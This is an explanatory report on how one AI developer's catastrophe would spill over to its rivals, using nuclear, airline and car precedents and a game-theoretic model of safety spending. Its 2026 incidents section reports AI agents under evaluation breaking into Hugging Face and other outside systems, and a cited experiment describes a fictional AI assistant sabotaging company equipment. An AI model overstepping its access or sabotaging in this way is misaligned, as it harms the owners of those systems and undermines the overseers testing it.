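# Shared fate among competing AI developers: when exposure to a common catastrophe leads firms to cooperate on safety

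## What a community of fate is

A community of fate is a group of firms any one of which could cause a disaster that would badly harm them all. In March 1979, for example, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the backlash from the public and regulators reached companies that had no part in the accident. The operators of other American reactors concluded that they were "hostages of each other". Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry then changed its safety standards and the way it ran its plants.

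"Hostage" is a good word for a utility that could run its own reactors without a fault and still lose its business because of another company's mistake. A year after the 1979 accident, Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* quoted an industry official, who stayed anonymous to protect his job, as saying, "we're fighting for our lives." Time also reported that the industry's troubles began well before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and reactors became more expensive to build, so the accident does not explain the whole decline. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, an interviewer suggested to David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American watchdog group, that a nuclear accident anywhere is an accident everywhere. In PBS's *The NRC Is Not Doing Its Job*, Lochbaum replied with a saying of the group's founder, Henry Kendall,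 that you can't have only half of a boat sink.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the companies building the most capable AI systems share a common fate, and that one careless developer could bring down the whole industry. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, though the company did not fund the research.

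### Where the term comes from

Sociologists have mostly used "community of fate" for groups larger and more desperate than an industry. *Community of Fate*, an encyclopedia entry (Baehr, 2016), connects the term with the old questions of how a society split by class and power holds together, how states get citizens to risk death in war, and why some mass responses to emergencies succeed and others fail. Propagandists have also used the phrase. An earlier article, *Social extremity, communities of fate, and the sociology of SARS* (Baehr, 2005), defines it more narrowly as a temporary form of life, created by duress, that cuts across the usual divisions. Its main case is Hong Kong during the SARS epidemic of 2003, which it compares with Montreal fighting smallpox and the captives of the Warsaw Ghetto.

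The word "temporary" matters for industries because a bond created by a common emergency may loosen as the emergency recedes. Nuclear operators founded their joint inspection body nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, according to testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, while they were still alarmed. AI developers would have to organise around a disaster that most of them know only from forecasts.

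In insurance, by contrast, people create a common fate on purpose. Carol Heimer's *Reactive Risk and Rational Action* (1985) examines reactive risks, her term for risks where the chance of a loss changes with the policyholder's behaviour. A shipowner whose insurer will pay for the whole ship has less reason to keep it seaworthy. So the insurer writes a contract that leaves part of the loss with the owner, for instance through a deductible, and both lose money if the ship sinks. Such terms create a "community of fate" between insurer and insured, with prevention as the common aim. The Climate and Community Institute's *What is insurance?* applies the same phrase to the policyholders themselves, whose contributions go into one pool that pays for whichever of them suffers a calamity. Rival firms are more like these policyholders than like an insurer and its client, although policyholders choose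 to share their fate and the nuclear operators did not.

In political science, the phrase appears mainly in research on labour unions. *In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi, 2013) compares unions in Australia and the United States to explain why some make sacrifices for people who will never be members. The explanation involves a wider community of fate, in which members treat their own welfare as bound up with that of outsiders. Levi and Ahlquist describe a retired Australian dockworker who, many years earlier, had heard at a lunchtime meeting that Dutch ships were coming to Sydney to load arms for use against the Indonesian rebellion. He joined the embargo against the ships, although he had not known about the rebellion before the meeting and had no sympathy with the communism of some of his union's leaders.

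It is hard to see what the dockworker stood to lose if the rebellion failed. *An injury to all*, a review of Ahlquist and Levi's book, raises this problem. It says the communities in the book rest on members' feelings and may be imaginary, in the sense that Ahlquist and Levi do not discuss whether the people members felt tied to were in contact with the union or ever did anything in return.

### Exposure and obligation

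"Community of fate" has been used to describe both losses that in fact arrive together and people who feel bound to one another. Zhao (2019), in *Solidarity, Fate-Sharing, and Community*, distinguishes involuntary fate-sharing from fate-sharing by commitment. In the involuntary kind, some mechanism correlates what happens to the members of a group, whatever they think of each other. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Zhao quotes, called this a "common lot" and reserved the term for goods and harms that are "necessarily collective and indivisible". To illustrate commitment, Zhao gives the example of a prisoner of war whose captors secretly offer him early release because his father is an important figure in the military. He stays with his platoon, although only his own decision now ties his fate to theirs.

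Firms are a community of fate if one firm's disaster would badly hurt the others, whether or not their managers have noticed. American nuclear operators were already one in February 1979, but they seem not to have known it until the Three Mile Island accident the following month. What developed later looks more like obligation, and Rees has chapters on "Industrial Morality" and "Communal Pressure". Shared exposure led to obligation in this industry, but one case doesn't show that it usually does, and the dockworker example shows that obligation can arise with hardly any exposure.

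Exposure also comes in degrees, which Feinberg's "indivisible" leaves out. A firm's shared exposure is its loss from a catastrophe caused by a rival, divided by its loss from the same catastrophe if it were the cause. If an accident would cost a company $10 billion when it happened there and $4 billion when it happened at a competitor, the company's shared exposure is 0.4. Feinberg's common lot is the limiting case of 1, where a firm loses as much from a rival's accident as from its own. Real industries presumably fall below that. Chemical companies in the 1980s faced losses and new regulation after each accident "no matter who was at fault", according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, but the firm that had the accident still lost the most.

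### Why groups fail to do what would help them

People often fail to protect something they all depend on, even when everyone can see the danger. Economists call this a collective action problem, and four ideas from their study of it come up often in arguments about AI.

An externality is an effect on someone who had no part in the transaction. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the example of car brakes. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure would have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had chosen to buy or ride in the car. A manufacturer that does not have to pay for harm to pedestrians will tend to spend too little on preventing it. In a community of fate, the outsiders harmed by one firm's failure include its competitors.

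Free-riding means benefiting from safety measures that others take without contributing one's own share. Suppose ten households on a private road split the cost of clearing the snow, and one stops paying. That household can still use the cleared road, until enough neighbours also stop paying and the ploughing ends. An industry's reputation works in much the same way. Trout notes that where customers judge the industry as a whole, a firm that takes fewer precautions benefits from its competitors' higher standards.

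In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. At a seated concert, for example, each person sees better by standing, whether the others sit or stand. So everyone stands, and they get roughly the same view they would have had sitting down, but are less comfortable. Explaining this to the audience won't help, because they already understand it. Something has to make standing less attractive, such as an usher who tells people to sit.

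A coordination game can look the same from outside but needs a different remedy. In this kind of game, each party wants to cooperate only if enough others do. For example, a group of friends may stay on a bad messaging app for years, even though they would all prefer a better one, because nobody wants to be there alone. Once most of them have moved, the rest follow and nobody has a reason to go back. Each friend only needs good reason to believe that the others will switch, so no enforcer is necessary.

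What it would take for AI developers to cooperate on safety depends on which of these two games they are playing. Trust and some way to check what rivals are doing could be nearly enough in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would cut corners even if it knew for certain that its rivals were being careful, and only a change in the gains and losses would stop it.

Askell and colleagues, all three of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote, treat the matter as one of degree. They list five conditions that make it likelier that companies will develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too:

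- the developers trust each other;
- they gain a lot together if all cooperate;
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate;
- they lose a lot together if nobody cooperates.

A community of fate bears most directly on the last of these, which Askell and colleagues call "Shared Downside". It has no obvious effect on the other four, because firms that face ruin in common could still distrust one another and stand to gain a lot by getting ahead. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They say they don't believe this but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so. People who work at AI companies may well feel obligations to the public that are not reflected in the payoffs.

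Good intentions would not be enough either. Trout points to the unilateralist's curse, an idea from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. Suppose five developers want only what is best for humanity, but each has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If each judges independently and acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one releases such a system is about 41 percent (one minus 0.9 to the fifth power). The most mistaken developer decides for everyone, and adding developers makes a bad mistake more likely. This risk exists even when nobody is free-riding, so it is a separate reason to share information before acting.

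### Which firms, and which catastrophes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026 the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi are close behind and let anyone download many of their models. Which companies count is a matter of judgement, and the answer changes with each new release. This report includes a company if an accident with its system could plausibly do serious harm to the other developers, which may well include firms slightly behind the leaders.

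AI developers probably don't all have the same amount at stake. If the market for AI collapsed, Google and Meta would still have their advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

"Catastrophe" covers a wide range of events. The mildest are accidents that wreck the industry's reputation but kill few people or none. Three Mile Island, for example, badly damaged the nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth, although a witness told the Senate committee that radiation from American commercial plants had injured no member of the public in more than fifty years of operation. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Both that accident and the one at Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened movements against nuclear power in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland. The equivalent for AI would be what Trout calls a new "AI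 winter", in which the industry shrinks or collapses and trust in the technology takes a generation to rebuild.

Disasters with mass casualties are further along the scale. Trout's list includes criminals using AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) causing critical infrastructure to fail, whether a criminal directs them or their operators have lost control. The most extreme case is an AI system that nobody can stop and that kills so many people that its makers are among the dead.

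How firms share these losses depends on how severe the accident is. A mild accident harms rivals only if customers, voters and regulators blame the whole industry, and a developer with a good safety record has some hope of persuading them not to. In the most extreme case, a developer with an excellent safety record is destroyed along with the careless one, regardless of public opinion. Its shared exposure is 1, and Feinberg's word "indivisible" is accurate only at this extreme.

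Cooperation may not be easiest where exposure is complete. Nuclear operators learned that they shared a fate from an accident they survived. AI developers could not learn from a catastrophe that killed them, so they would have to act on an argument about the risk, and they disagree about how good that argument is. Trout sees no reason why the AI industry could not organise before its disaster, and perhaps there is none in principle. But the nuclear case is not evidence that it will, because nuclear operators organised after their accident.

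Firms that share a fate may also cooperate to hide damaging information. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer of its reactors, and the case began to reveal damning facts about how the owner had run the plant and how the manufacturer had controlled quality. Trout recounts that other nuclear companies put pressure on both parties, and they abruptly settled out of court. The operators were acting as hostages of each other, and they cooperated to keep the story out of the news. Shared exposure gives firms a common interest in avoiding the loss. They can make their plants safer, but keeping quiet can also seem to protect them, at least for a while, as can leaving someone else to pay for safety.

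AI developers could be as exposed to one another as the nuclear operators were and still not cooperate. Exposure is a matter of what firms stand to lose, which could in principle be measured. Managers choose whether to cooperate, and they do so under pressure from investors and competitors while guessing what everyone else will do.

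## How one developer's catastrophe would reach its rivals

One company's accident can physically harm its competitors and bring new rules that apply to all of them. Customers may stop trusting the whole industry, and insurers and investors may want more money for the same risk. Sometimes the competitors turn out to use the same supplier or have the same technical flaw. Economists call all these harms spillover. An opposing effect, business stealing, benefits rivals when customers, staff or capital leave the firm that had the accident.

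Most attempts to measure spillover are event studies of share prices. The researcher estimates how a company's shares usually move with the market, then predicts how they would have moved without the accident. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. If a share that normally moves in step with the market falls 5 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is −4 percent. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative figure. This method measures investors' expectations, which can be wrong, but investors have money at stake and react long before the slower consequences appear in a company's accounts.

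### Physical harm and new rules

The meltdown at Three Mile Island did not physically damage any other company's reactor. AI developers are more closely connected because many rent computing from the same cloud companies and buy chips from the same few makers. If one developer's agent disabled a large cloud provider, competitors that use that provider might have to stop work the same afternoon. A good reputation would not protect them from this kind of harm, but having a second cloud provider might.

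New rules adopted after an accident can affect competitors that the accident itself did not. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, report that in the four years after the accident, companies cancelled several proposed nuclear plants, safety rules became stricter, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission delayed certifying newly finished plants. Even a utility with a spotless record bore the cost of that delay if it had a new reactor waiting for approval.

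Investors in several countries reacted to the Fukushima accident under different governments, so their reactions can be compared. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, studied the daily share prices of nuclear utilities and alternative-energy companies in four countries. They estimated how the shares normally behaved over roughly three years up to the day before the earthquake, then added up the abnormal returns over the first five trading days after it.

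| Country | Nuclear utilities | Alternative-energy companies |
|---|---|---|
| France | −6.3% | +13.4% |
| Germany | −6.4% | +39.6% |
| Japan | −9.9% | +3.2% |
| United States | −3.2% | −0.5% |

The Japanese nuclear figure includes Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant. Without Tepco it shrinks to −3.0 percent, so German utilities did worse in that first week than Tepco's Japanese competitors. The German government had announced on 14 March, three days after the earthquake, that it would reconsider its nuclear policy. In the United States the losses were not statistically significant, which Ferstl and colleagues take to mean that investors expected no policy change there.

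The exact ranking means little, because some of these groups are tiny, with one French company in each column and only two German utilities, and the French and German nuclear losses are only weakly significant. But the pattern fits the idea that a foreign accident hurts a firm mainly through what its own government is likely to do next. AI developers sell in many countries, so one could keep its home market after a rival's disaster but lose its European one. New rules may not hurt every developer equally, and a large one might even welcome an expensive licence that smaller competitors can't afford.

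### Lost trust

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described the "reputation commons". Firms in an industry share one reputation when outsiders cannot tell the careful firms from the careless ones. The term compares that reputation to a shared pasture, which all the herders use and any one of them can ruin.

*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which studies European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good. The usual illustration of a weak-link good is an island where each family maintains its own stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so a family that builds higher than the rest gets no extra protection. If AI is like this, one careless developer will bring the reputation of five careful ones down to roughly its own level.

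Whether AI is like this depends on what customers can see. Trout thinks that ordinary users can judge the everyday reliability of competing chatbots fairly well, because reviewers and public benchmarks document their mistakes. Business customers have a harder time, since the effects of using an AI system throughout a company are difficult to foresee. Neither kind of customer has much evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, since a chatbot that seldom invents facts could still help somebody make a weapon.

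The economist Jean Tirole's 1996 model of collective reputation explains how a group's bad name can outlast the people who earned it. In the model, a series of outsiders each decide whether to trust a member of the group with something valuable. They know only a little about that member's past, so they also consider how the group has behaved. Some members are always honest, some are always dishonest, and the rest are opportunists, who behave well only if a clean record will earn them enough trust later to make up for what they could gain by cheating today.

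The model has two self-sustaining outcomes. When the group has a good reputation, outsiders trust any member with no known offence, so opportunists behave well to keep their records clean. When the group has a bad reputation, outsiders are wary even of those members. Opportunists then gain little from a clean record, so they cheat, which justifies the suspicion. One bad period can push the group from the first outcome into the second, and it can stay there for a long time because outsiders cannot tell innocent newcomers from old offenders who were never caught.

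Tirole's examples were mainly officials in a corrupt service and employees of a firm, so applying the model to competing companies takes an extra step. If it does apply, AI developers that survived a rival's catastrophe might become less careful, because care would no longer win them any trust. Nuclear operators became more careful after Three Mile Island, but that may have been partly because regulators could take away their licences.

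The best measurement of lost trust comes from the car industry. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the scandal as a natural experiment on the other German carmakers. Part of their method is a difference-in-differences comparison, which uses sales of comparable cars from elsewhere to estimate roughly what would have happened without the scandal. For example, if sales of German cars fell 30 percent while sales of the other cars rose 5 percent, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 35 percentage points. They combined this comparison with a model of what buyers will pay for different cars, and found that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by $2,057 on average and cut those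 makers' annual sales by 34.6 percent.

That is a very large loss for companies that did not make the cars in question. A simple comparison with Japanese and American carmakers would exaggerate the damage, because some buyers who gave up on German cars presumably switched to those makers, although modelling demand directly should help with this. The buyers were not necessarily being unfair, since they may have reasoned that if one German manufacturer found it necessary to cheat, others under the same pressures probably did too.

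The spillover in this case followed nationality. German carmakers as a group suffered compared with the rest, though some buyers may also have lost faith in diesel engines or in carmakers generally. Nobody knows in advance what the public would blame after an AI disaster. It might blame chatbots, American companies, or models that anyone can download, and a developer's exposure would depend on whether it fell into the blamed category.

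Psychologists have begun to test how blame spreads between AI systems. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two online experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant followed standard procedure and downloaded specialised software for its job. In others, it deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to create an excuse for falling behind, and the disruption got many of its colleagues into trouble. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, and how likely assistants of its kind were in general.

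The misdeed raised the average rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. So in this experiment people generalised about assistants whether they were chatbots or humans.

In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans hardly moved (4.05 against 4.15). Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans vary. They did not test this explanation. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants. In that work, a mistake by one AI in a government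 welfare programme lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly than humans in general, which weakens the case for calling the result a "double standard". The spillover was also partial. The rating for all AIs rose by 1.10 points, about 40 percent of the 2.79-point rise in Ezal's own rating.

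Neither experiment named a company, which matters more than the exact percentages. Participants could blame one AI or all AIs, but they could not blame OpenAI and excuse Google. Other studies that Manoli and colleagues review found that people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. If the public also blames an AI's developer more than the AI itself, brand names could keep some of the damage from spreading to rivals. Participants also gave their ratings right after a short story about an office, and opinions might differ in the months after a real disaster.

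### Capital, insurance and shared suppliers

Investors distinguished between utilities after the Three Mile Island accident. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005) reports Bowen and colleagues' figures for 83 American utilities over the five weeks after the accident. Relative to expectations, the shares of the whole group fell by an average of 4 percent. Utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6 percent, and those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island plant, lost 6.9 percent.

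The last two figures are nearly the same. If investors had been very worried about a flaw in Babcock & Wilcox's design, its customers should have done clearly worse than other nuclear utilities, but on these averages they did hardly any worse. Having a different design also gave utilities little protection. American utilities lost value after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, even though the Soviet reactor there was of a different basic type from almost all American ones. Aktar found larger losses among utilities that ran more nuclear capacity or were already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A firm's own safety record therefore made some difference, but even firms with good records lost value.

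Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, reached a different conclusion using weekly prices over a much longer period, 60 weeks on either side of the accident. The cumulative abnormal return of General Public Utilities, the plant's owner, reached −121.6 percent after a year (the total can fall below −100 percent because it adds up weekly percentages). But for 17 utilities that operated reactors and 28 that had none, the total fluctuated around zero, and Chen and colleagues judged the effect on them negligible.

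The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. After the accident, the nuclear group's weekly returns had a standard deviation of about 2 percent. Random movements of that size can easily add up to 15 percent over 60 weeks, which could hide a loss of 6.6 percent in five weeks. Chen and colleagues also ran a more elaborate test, which allowed for changes in how risky the shares were. They found no significant abnormal return even for General Public Utilities, which had told its shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help. Because the test can miss a loss like that, it is weak evidence that other companies lost nothing.

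An accident can also make it more expensive for competitors to raise money. Aktar reports that *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that the extra interest lenders demand for risk rose after the accident for all electric utilities, including those without reactors, and rose much more for those with them. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* (Linke and Zumwalt, 1980) found that the betas of nuclear utilities were about the same before and after. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market, and in standard finance theory it determines the return that shareholders require. So lenders seem to have charged the industry more, while the evidence on shareholders is mixed.

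Competitors may even have to pay part of the bill. On 13 April 2011, news broke that Tepco's liability for Fukushima would be capped and that other utilities might have to cover some of the compensation. Ferstl and colleagues found significant losses that day for every Japanese nuclear utility in their sample except Tepco.

Insurance premiums are probably a minor channel for AI catastrophes at the moment. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and established companies such as Munich Re sell insurance for AI risks, but Trout notes that the policies so far cover only small and medium accidents with AI products. The price of catastrophe cover can't rise much if hardly anyone sells it. Investors matter more, because OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for much of their growth with outside money. If a competitor's disaster frightened those investors, a developer could run short of money for computing even if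 it had lost no customers.

AI developers also share technical methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Trout points out that this technique and its descendants remain central to the most advanced systems. If an investigation traced a catastrophe to a weakness in the technique itself, customers and regulators would have good reason to suspect every other system that relied on it, and a rival's assurances about its safety culture would be irrelevant. This kind of spillover does not depend on public confusion, and better-informed customers might make it worse.

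### When rivals gain

A crash might persuade travellers to fly with a different airline, or it might persuade them to stay at home. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to measure both reactions at once, using the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. They reasoned that an airline can win passengers from the crashed one only where the two compete, so they measured how far the markets of each pair overlapped. They then fitted an equation of this form:

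abnormal return of another airline = a + b × market overlap

The constant a is the crash's effect on an airline that has no market in common with the crashed one. A negative a means there is spillover. The coefficient b measures how much better an airline does the more closely it competes with the crashed one, so a positive b means that passengers are switching airlines. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects, so an airline with enough overlap could gain overall while one with little overlap lost money.

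The balance also depends on how bad the accident is. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* finds that rival airlines' shares fall after disasters with many deaths and rise after those with few. Boeing's troubles in the first half of 2024 seem to belong with the milder cases. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025) studied eight incidents with its aircraft and found that its shares fell while those of its competitors Airbus and Embraer rose.

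Shared exposure has to take account of both forces, so a firm's loss from a rival's catastrophe is a net figure:

shared exposure = (spillover − gain from business stealing) ÷ loss from one's own catastrophe

In the earlier example, a company would lose $10 billion from its own accident and $4 billion from a competitor's. The $4 billion might be $6 billion in spillover minus $2 billion gained from customers who switched to it. If the competitor's customers were more willing to switch and the gain was $7 billion, the company would profit by $1 billion from the competitor's accident, and its shared exposure would be −0.1.

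The Fukushima study allows a rough estimate of shared exposure in a real industry. The difference between the Japanese averages with and without Tepco implies that Tepco's shares lost about 65 percent in the first week, while the other eight utilities lost 3 percent on average. If Tepco's loss is a fair guide to what the others would have lost from a disaster of their own, their shared exposure was about 0.05. Including the next four weeks raises it to about 0.1. This seems low for an industry that people cite as the model of a shared fate, but investors in April 2011 may not have foreseen Japan's long reactor shutdown.

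Electric utilities are also an unusual case because they could not take many customers from each other. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory, so a Pennsylvania family angry with General Public Utilities could not switch to a more careful company. Business stealing therefore did little to offset the spillover, and the companies that gained from Fukushima were outside the nuclear industry, above all German solar producers. AI developers compete for the same customers everywhere, and many businesses can replace one developer's model with another's in days. Other things being equal, AI developers' shared exposure should be lower than the utilities' was, at least for accidents after which people still want AI.

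If AI follows the pattern of the airlines, a developer stands to gain from a rival's minor accident and lose from a major one. It therefore has a commercial reason to help the rival prevent major accidents but not minor ones. But the same precautions often prevent both, and nobody can be sure beforehand how large an accident will be.

### The incidents of 2026

A series of security incidents in 2026 is the closest the AI industry has come to a test of these ideas, though none was close to a catastrophe. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site many developers use to publish their models. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also breached outside systems during tests.

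OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In principle, a pause lets rivals catch up, and a customer alarmed by the break-in could have moved to another developer. But Anthropic, Google and Meta, the obvious alternatives, had breaches of their own to explain. A rival can take business after an accident only if it looks safer, and a worried customer would have had trouble finding a leading developer that did.

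Nobody seems to have measured whether customers moved. An event study of share prices would be difficult, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time of the break-in. Google's parent company and Meta do have them, but so much else affects the share price of an advertising business that a small effect from AI would be hard to detect.

Several of the incidents involved the same evaluation contractor, Irregular. Even fierce competitors, then, can depend on one outside firm for part of their safety work, much as several utilities depended on Babcock & Wilcox for their reactors. The overlap alone does not mean that Irregular was at fault. But a mistake by such a contractor could affect several developers at once, and customers could not foresee it by comparing the developers' published safety policies.

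In September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed that it was investigating the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry was already under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it may not be regulatory spillover from that incident, despite its breadth. An industry-wide inquiry can still burden a developer with legal fees and take up its managers' time, even if its own models have never broken into anything.

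## Why shared exposure alone does not stop free-riding

Even if a rival's catastrophe would harm a developer nearly as much as its own, the developer will not necessarily take more care, because its care prevents only the accidents it would have caused itself. The more accidents it expects from rivals, the less it gains by preventing one of its own.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes this problem using airline luggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta in a bag that was transferred at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bag from an airline that doesn't.

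In their two-airline example, an airline without screening has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10 percent chance of passing one to the other airline. An explosion costs 1,000. Screening costs 185 and catches every bomb that an airline would have loaded itself. If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 on average, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180 on average, because one time in ten a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to, which makes this a coordination game. If screening cost 210, neither airline would buy it whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both bought it. This would be a prisoner's dilemma.

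AI developers differ from airlines in two ways that make their position harder. First, an AI catastrophe could hurt every developer at once, whereas a bomb destroys one plane. Kunreuther and Heal compare airlines with computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the rest. As such a network grows, the benefit of protecting one machine while the others stay unprotected shrinks towards zero. Second, a developer cannot refuse its share of a public backlash, whereas an airline can refuse luggage from a careless competitor. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could organise such refusals.

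### Five developers

The same reasoning can apply to AI with a few changes. The calculations below adapt Kunreuther and Heal's model using invented numbers and do not report their results.

Suppose five identical developers each have a 10 percent chance (p) of causing a catastrophe in any year, or a 2 percent chance (q) if they pay c for safety. A developer loses 100 (L) from its own catastrophe and sL from a rival's, where s is its shared exposure. Losses don't add up, so a developer hit by its own catastrophe and a rival's in the same year loses 100, not 200. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) makes the same assumption, on the grounds that a victim can die only once.

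Care lowers a developer's own risk by 8 percentage points, so at first sight it is worth 8. But sometimes a rival will have a catastrophe in the very year that the developer's care prevents one. The developer then loses sL anyway, and its care has saved it only the difference between L and sL. If S is the chance that no rival causes a catastrophe, this happens in a fraction 1 − S of cases. So it is worth paying for care when

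c < (p − q) · L · [1 − s(1 − S)]

In the extreme case of s = 1, a rival's catastrophe is as bad for a firm as its own. If all four rivals are careless, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and care is worth 8 × 0.656, or about 5.2. If all four are careful, the chance is 0.98⁴, or 0.922, and care is worth about 7.4.

When care costs less than 5.2, every developer is careful regardless of what the others do. Between 5.2 and 7.4, a developer is careful only if enough others are. Above 7.4, a developer is never careful out of self-interest, even if all its rivals are careful.

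The five developers would gain from jointly deciding to take care even at much higher costs than that. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 41.0 percent if nobody pays for care and 9.6 percent if everybody does. That reduction is worth 31.3 to each developer, so when care costs between 7.4 and 31.3, all would be better off if all paid, yet none pays alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it covers most of the range of costs at which care is worth having. The table gives each developer's expected cost for the year, including what it spends on care, when care costs 20.

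| | All four rivals careful | All four rivals careless |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for care | 29.6 | 55.7 |
| The developer does not pay | 17.0 | 41.0 |

A developer does better by cutting corners in both columns of the table. With four careful rivals, it is better off by 12.6, even though it knows exactly how likely a catastrophe is and that it would lose everything in one. The table also leaves out any prize for being first, which would further increase the advantage of cutting corners.

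The prisoner's dilemma would remain even if losses added up, so that two catastrophes hurt a developer twice as much as one. Care would then be worth 8 to the developer whatever its rivals did. There would no longer be a range of costs in which it waits for the others, but it would still free-ride at every cost from 8 to 40.

More developers would weaken each one's incentive to take care. With ten developers and s = 1, care is worth only 3.1 to a developer whose rivals are all careless, and with twenty it is worth 1.1. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, by LaCroix and Mohseni, uses a different model, which describes how cooperation spreads through a population, and also concludes that small groups may help to sustain cooperation. It is therefore encouraging that only a small number of companies are at the frontier of AI.

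### When a few firms can tip the rest

When care costs between 5.2 and 7.4, persuasion can work. Suppose it costs 6. If all five developers are careless, none will start alone. If one commits to care anyway, care is worth 5.7 to each of the others, which is still too little. Once two have committed, it is worth 6.2, so a third joins and the last two follow. The first two don't regret committing, because their own care is worth 7.4 to them when everyone is careful. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group whose commitment leads the rest to follow the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest such group to win over.

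When the firms are unequal, making one firm careful may be enough to get the rest to follow, and that firm may be the most dangerous one. Suppose one of the five developers has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when careless, and that reducing this to 2 percent would cost it 30, while care costs the other four only 5 each. While everyone is careless, each of the four values its own care at 4.1, less than it costs, and doesn't pay for it. If the dangerous developer became careful, that value would rise to 5.7 and all four would pay. The dangerous developer won't become careful on its own, because its care saves it at most 25.8. But the other four could cover its full cost, at 7.5 each, and still be much better off.

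Safety agreements that begin with the companies most eager to sign may do little. Those companies may already have been careful, in which case their signing gives the others no new reason to be. Heal and Kunreuther find that in some cases the firms with the most influence over other firms are the ones that impose the most risk on them.

None of this helps when care costs 20. Even if four developers had committed to care, the fifth would still save money by holding out, and each of the four would save money by dropping out. A penalty would have to exceed 12.6 to change a developer's choice when the other four are careful.

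### What a rival's care is worth

So far, shared exposure (s) has been 1. The next table shows what changes as s rises from 0. The value of a rival's care is what a developer would gain if one careless rival became careful, assuming everyone else already was.

| Shared exposure (s) | Value of own care, rivals careless | Value of own care, rivals careful | Value of one rival's care | All gain if all pay, up to a cost of |
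|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 31.3 |

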